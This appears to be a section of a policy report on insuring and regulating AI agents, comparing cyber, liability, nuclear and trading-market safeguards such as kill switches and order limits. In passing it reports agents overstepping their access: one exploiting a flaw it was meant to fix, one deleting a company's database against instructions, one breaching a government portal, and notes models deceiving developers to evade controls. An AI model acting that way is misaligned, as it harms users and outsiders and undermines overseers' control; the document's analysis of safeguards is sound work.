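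### Cyber policies when there is no attacker

An AI agent can do as much damage as an intruder by using access its owner gave it, and most cyber policies weren't written with that in mind. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent instead exploits a flaw and exposes private data, although nobody has broken in.

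Beazley, QBE and MSIG are among the insurers reviewing their policies because of such cases. Most insurers are clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than excluding AI from it. QBE says it still covers losses when an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident, but that might not help a firm like PocketOS.

Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, one for when a single model harms many organisations at once and another for when an agent working as designed makes a costly decision. The first would protect insurers from ruin but remove cover for the largest losses. Munich Re valued the cyber insurance market at nearly $15bn last year, according to Claims Journal. The CrowdStrike outage alone may have cost customers $10bn, though insurers covered only a small part of that.

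### AI exclusions in general liability policies

General liability policies mainly cover claims for injury and damaged property. Until recently, most had no wording about AI, so insurers often covered AI-related harm without including the risk in their premiums. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with hacking losses, which insurers covered by accident 20 years ago before excluding them and beginning to sell separate cyber policies.

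In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes claims such as defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage from policies covering products and completed work.

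All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. That definition covers almost any current AI agent. The wording might also affect a claim for an injury caused by a machine if an engineer used AI for part of the machine's design.

Hinton reports 2,369 records of such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, but Kenneally warns that an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. The executive at ISO's parent company who helped write the exclusions told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies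 Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but the small number of claims also explains why insurers are nervous, since it gives them little evidence for setting a price.

These exclusions would have made little difference to most outsiders in the earlier cases, who lost time and money but had no injuries or property damage. They would matter more to a patient injured because an agent disabled a hospital's computers. If the firm that ran the agent were small, its insurance might be the only money available to compensate the patient.

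### Policies written for AI agents

The insurer Cowbell announced a policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it goes on sale on 1 January 2027. An "AI Incident" triggers the cover, even without a hack, if an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output.

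The first-party coverage may pay for investigating the incident, correcting the agent's output, recovering from bad payments and covering runaway usage charges. The third-party coverage may pay claims for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage. In one of Cowbell's examples, a bookkeeping agent uses outdated tax rates, and clients sue to recover the resulting penalties. This suggests the policy covers some purely financial losses, but the announcement doesn't give the limits, prices or full exclusions, so it's hard to tell how much a victim could receive.

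Cowbell will consider how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls apply, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*. This could reward careful businesses if it lowers their premiums by enough. Cowbell will sell the policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

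Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL already sell cover for risks such as false outputs and poor model performance. A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that sees what agents do can judge how careful a client is much better than one that relies on a questionnaire. But so far this is only a plan from a company with a product to sell, and the $10m Harbor has raised would cover only a twentieth of the $200m loss in the shared-model example.

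Kenneally told Hinton that specialised policies are usually narrow and that their limits can be low compared with the risk. These policies are better suited to frequent, modest losses than to one failure that affects thousands of firms.

### War exclusions

Insurers have long excluded war from their policies because it can harm many policyholders at once. Merck sued the insurers that used this exclusion to refuse its claim for losses from the NotPetya malware. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion required military action and so didn't apply. Merck and its remaining insurers settled in 2024.

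Insurers have since tightened their wording. From March 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) proposed an updated war exclusion for general liability policies, to take effect in January 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025).

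An accident like the one at Hugging Face would not normally fall under these exclusions, because no state was behind it. But if a military released an agent that spread beyond its target, as NotPetya did, companies far from the conflict might not be covered. They would also have to argue with their insurers about who released the agent, which could take years.

### Compulsory insurance for cars and nuclear reactors

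Governments already require insurance for some activities that can cause more harm than the responsible person could pay for.

| Scheme | Who must insure | Minimum cover | Who pays above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Great Britain | Users of motor vehicles | Unlimited for injuries, £1.2m for property | The driver, for further property damage |
| Cars in California | Drivers and owners | $30,000 per injured person, $60,000 per accident, $15,000 for property | The driver, if able to pay |
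| Large US nuclear reactors | Plant operators | $500m per site, plus a shared pool | No guaranteed source |

British motor insurers must generally pay injured victims even if the driver broke the terms of the policy. A fund paid for by insurers also compensates many victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. California's minimum insurance limits are so low that the cost of a serious injury can easily exceed them.

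The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the American nuclear insurance scheme. If an accident costs more than the $500m that the site's insurers provide, the operators of all large reactors, including those not involved in the accident, must contribute up to about $158m per reactor, payable over several years. There are about 95 reactors, so the pool adds roughly $15bn. After a serious enough accident, operators also give up many legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

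The Act caps the industry's liability. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate victims beyond the cap, but has set no money aside. The pool has never had to pay, even after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when the plant's insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. Damage from a worse accident could easily exceed the cap. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10tn, several times what the American scheme could provide.

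### Whether a similar scheme would work for AI

Weil, whose case for strict liability depends on companies being able to pay, also favours requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance. Compulsory insurance would be most useful for small firms that give agents access to other people's data or money. It would guarantee their victims some compensation. If an agent was so dangerous that a firm couldn't afford to insure it, the firm would have to limit what the agent could do.

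The nuclear pool is probably a better model for the leading labs than ordinary insurance. If each lab had to help pay for the others' accidents, it would have a reason to object when a rival ran careless tests. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, though fear of stricter regulation was surely part of the reason.

The lack of loss data is a serious but not decisive objection. For $1bn of cover, a fair premium is $10m if the yearly chance of a full loss is one in 100, but $100,000 if it is one in 10,000, and insurers have little evidence for choosing between those figures. If they refused to sell the required cover, the requirement would work as a ban. Nuclear insurers had the same problem in 1957 and offered only $60m per plant. The government promised another $500m until the industry's own pool could take over. That arrangement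 got reactors built, but taxpayers carried most of the insured risk.

A scheme would also need to define which losses it covers. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help stranded passengers or companies like Hugging Face if the law still denied them compensation for purely financial loss. It also wouldn't reach someone who anonymously runs a downloaded model on a rented server. A fund like the British one for hit-and-run victims could compensate the victims in such cases, but it would have to distinguish harm caused by AI agents from ordinary hacking, which is often difficult.

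Coverage limits are the hardest problem. Suppose five labs each carried $500m of insurance and promised up to $10bn to a shared pool. After an accident at one of them, $50.5bn would be available. That would easily cover the break-ins of 2026, but only about 2.5% of the $2tn disaster used to illustrate Weil's proposal for punitive damages. Unless the labs remained liable above the limit, as Californian drivers do, they would have no financial reason to prevent the other 97.5% of the harm.

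## What the cases imply for mandatory safeguards

A lab has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it and its insurers could pay for. A regulator can deal with this by requiring a safeguard before anything goes wrong and fining firms that lack it. American stock markets have had mandatory automatic safeguards since 1988, with mixed results.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares rules and lawsuits on four points: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. Lawsuits often cost less to run because they arise only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check firms that never have one.

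Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that combining the two policies is often best. In his model, the regulator can't tell risky firms from safe ones, so it sets one standard for all of them. Suppose an accident would do $1m of harm at one firm and $9m at another. At each firm, the chance of an accident is $10,000 divided by what the firm spends on care, so spending $100,000 leaves a 10% chance. Each firm expects to pay for 64% of any harm it causes.

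| | Safer firm spends | Riskier firm spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $100,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Lawsuits alone | $80,000 | $240,000 | $820,000 |
| One rule alone | $224,000 | $224,000 | $894,000 |
| Both | $100,000 | $240,000 | $815,000 |

With both a rule and lawsuits, the regulator can require only $100,000 of care, because the threat of lawsuits makes the riskier firm spend $240,000 anyway. But if the firms expected to pay for only 25% of the harm, lawsuits alone would bring the total cost to $1m. The $224,000 rule would then be the best option, and adding lawsuits to it would change nothing.

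By Shavell's test, an agent that acts on its user's own property needs few rules. PocketOS knew what its database was worth, noticed the deletion within minutes and had to bear part of the loss. No regulator could have known that one of PocketOS's files contained a dangerous access key. The main exception is the agent's behaviour, which the vendor understands much better than the user does.

The case for rules is stronger when an agent can reach outsiders' systems. The lab still knows more than the regulator, but the harm could exceed what the lab can pay, and courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. Victims may also never learn who harmed them. A sensible rule would therefore require the lab to have safeguards and show that they work, but let it choose many of the details. American regulators took this approach with stockbrokers.

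### Limits on orders before they reach the market

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that look erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must generally control these checks itself rather than leave them to its customers. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

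Brokers had to comply with most of the rule by July 2011, and the SEC gave them until 30 November to set the credit and capital limits. Knight broke the rule eight months after that second deadline.

Other brokers had limits that were too loose to work. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Its faulty orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell 99%. Merrill paid a $12.5m penalty. After the investigation began, it cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, so tighter limits had evidently been practical earlier.

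The rule's successes are harder to count because a blocked order never reaches the market. Citigroup's 2022 error, made under similar British rules, gives some idea of how much blocking helps. According to the FCA, automatic blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken orders, but the rest still came to more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

The SEC expected the Market Access Rule to cost 1,375 brokers $112.9m a year, or about $82,000 each. Some firms predicted far higher costs, including one that expected to spend more than $2m a year building the technology. On the SEC's figure, the rule would save brokers money if it prevented one trading loss like Knight's $458m every four years. But most of that loss was a transfer. If each such failure causes a net loss of $60m, the rule would have to prevent almost two a year to be worth its cost to society. The better argument for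 the rule is that it might prevent a much larger failure that bankrupts a broker or sets off a crash.

### Price bands and trading halts

Since 2013, American exchanges have also blocked trades outside a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band was initially 5% either side of the average for most large companies and 10% for most others, and it was wider near the start of the day. If prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. In the flash crash, a 5% band would have stopped a $40 share from suddenly selling for $20.

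Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared these bands with the simpler single-share halts that exchanges introduced in June 2010. They found no overall fall in cancelled trades, which they used as a rough measure of obvious errors. Price bands may still be much better than no safeguard, but the study gives little reason to think they prevented more errors than the simpler halts did.

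Halts can also make a disruption worse. On 24 August 2015, 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds moved sharply enough to trigger a pause, according to *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* puts the number of halts that morning at 1,278. Many of the shares the funds held had not started trading, which made the funds hard to value. SEC staff found that NYSE Arca's narrow price bands then slowed the recovery, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

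A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Fears about Covid-19 triggered it four times in March 2020, once just a second after the market opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and calmed trading. The group consisted of exchanges and other industry representatives, who were partly judging their own system.

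Other research mostly agrees. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the worst-hit shares. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found no sign that traders rushed to sell before a halt. Still, four halts within ten days of the same crisis are weak evidence.

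The software behind a safeguard can fail too. In June 2024 the New York Stock Exchange wrongly halted about 40 stocks and showed trades with Berkshire Hathaway down 99% (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024). The operator of the price-band system said the problem might have come from a new software release (Fortune, 2024). The exchange cancelled the erroneous Berkshire trades.

An AI vendor could pause a faulty model for all its customers, much like a market-wide trading halt. But a stock exchange can use a single index to trigger a halt, while a vendor would have to recognise a common fault in thousands of unrelated tasks. Pausing the model would also leave some of those tasks half finished.

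### Regulation SCI and Europe's kill switches

Failures at exchanges led the SEC to adopt Regulation SCI in 2014. It requires exchanges and other important market systems to test their backups with their members, fix problems, and tell the SEC about disruptions and intrusions. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) acknowledges that no measure can eliminate such failures.

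Breaking the reporting rule can bring a substantial penalty. In 2024 the New York Stock Exchange's owner, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), and its affiliates agreed to pay $10m for failing to report a 2021 intrusion within 24 hours. ICE had found no sign that the attacker got beyond one remote-access device. ICE's technical staff took four days after confirming the intrusion to tell its legal and compliance staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *A $10 Million Civil Penalty for Delayed Reporting*. *Enforcement* (2024) reports that two SEC commissioners called the penalty "disproportionately large" for such a minor event.

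The objection to large fines has some merit, since heavy fines for minor lapses could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. But a short reporting deadline would still be useful. Australia's government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal.

European rules go further in telling trading firms how to manage their software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test trading algorithms away from live markets and have a designated person approve each one. Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the algorithm's positions, on the price, size and number of its orders, and on the number of markets it can send orders to. The firm must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017),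 guidance from the EU's markets regulator, calls this ability essential.

Exchanges need a kill switch as well. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and can't do it itself. Mizuho was in that position in 2005, when the Tokyo exchange's system rejected its cancellation.

A kill switch can't undo what has already happened. Citigroup had sold $1.4bn of shares before its trader cancelled the rest, and PocketOS's agent deleted the database before anyone could have stopped it. Limits on what an agent can do are therefore more useful than a kill switch against a single fast mistake. A kill switch helps more when the harm comes from a long series of actions, as in the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face.

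### Default passwords and the Cyber Resilience Act

Britain has banned shared default passwords on most internet-connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. Each device needs its own password or one that the user chooses. Manufacturers must also explain how to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

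Britain's ban on default passwords would have blocked the 62 factory logins that Mirai used, but nobody seems to have measured how many infections it has prevented. It doesn't cover cameras that people already owned when it took effect, and newer botnets also exploit software flaws unrelated to passwords. By Nokia's count, the number of devices available for attacks kept rising in 2026, but that count is worldwide, so it is weak evidence of how well a British law works.

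The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers more of the problem. It entered into force in December 2024, and since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements apply, products will need secure default settings, and manufacturers will usually have to provide security updates for at least five years. Manufacturers will also have to check components made by others, which could reveal old software like Boa.

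Mandatory safeguards make sense even though securing one camera barely weakens a botnet, because a rule secures millions of devices at once. By the earlier rough estimate, four botnets caused $75 of damage per infected device. If better security costs $1 a device, it pays for itself when it prevents one infection for every 75 devices sold. If the damage is a tenth as large, the added security has to prevent one infection for every seven or eight devices.

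### What the law requires of AI agents in late 2026

Most current AI laws require developers to describe and report risks, but few set specific limits on what an agent can do.

| Law | Limits on actions | Means of stopping the system | Staged release | Incident reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No specific limits | Required | Not required | Usually within 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
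| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Required | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Within 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will require that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The rules usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent like the one PocketOS used.

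The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them. A voluntary code of practice lists staged access as one possible safeguard. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it may not have covered the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

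California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for risks from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation. As enacted, the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it didn't have to report an attack that cost outsiders $50m.

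New York's RAISE Act will have a shorter deadline but is otherwise similar. The October 2026 White House order on rogue agents covers more of the incidents that SB 53 leaves out, but a later administration could withdraw it more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

Congress has considered stronger controls. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. Firms that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1m a day. The bill comes closest to mandatory staged release, though it might not prevent an accident during a lab's own tests. Other federal proposals would override state AI laws, which could weaken incident reporting unless Congress replaced the state requirements with its own.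 Bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed them by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

### Compliance without safety, small firms and ageing rules

Merrill had written limits, which its chief executive had to certify, but they didn't work. An AI lab could likewise publish a detailed framework and then run its riskiest tests without the safeguards the framework describes. Regulators can make this harder by testing the safeguards directly, for example by sending a harmless but forbidden command to see whether anything blocks it.

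Mandates also burden small firms more relative to their revenue. The Market Access Rule's average annual cost of $82,000 would take 8% of revenue from a broker earning $1m, but less than 0.1% from one earning $100m. The SEC accepted that the rule might cause some small brokers to leave the market or merge, and thought the benefits justified it. California instead applies most of SB 53's duties only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. This spares start-ups but exempts the firms least able to pay for an accident. Compulsory insurance may be a better tool for those firms.

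Rules based on technical thresholds can become outdated quickly. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that needs three times the threshold today will need three-quarters of it in two years. The law would not cover an equally capable model trained then.

The Market Access Rule has lasted better and was still in force 15 years after its adoption, according to the SEC's *Federal Register 60-Day Notice* (2025). It has probably survived because it lets brokers set their own limits. Merrill abused that freedom, but a regulator could tie the limits to a measure that changes with the market, such as a stock's daily volume. A cap of 10% of that volume would have cut Merrill's limit from 5 million shares to 7,900, though large legitimate orders would then have needed approval.

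A similar rule for agents could require a person's approval before an agent deletes more than 1% of its user's records. The check has to run outside the agent, just as brokers can't rely on customers to check their own orders. PocketOS's agent didn't follow its instructions, but Railway's system could have blocked the deletion regardless of which model requested it.
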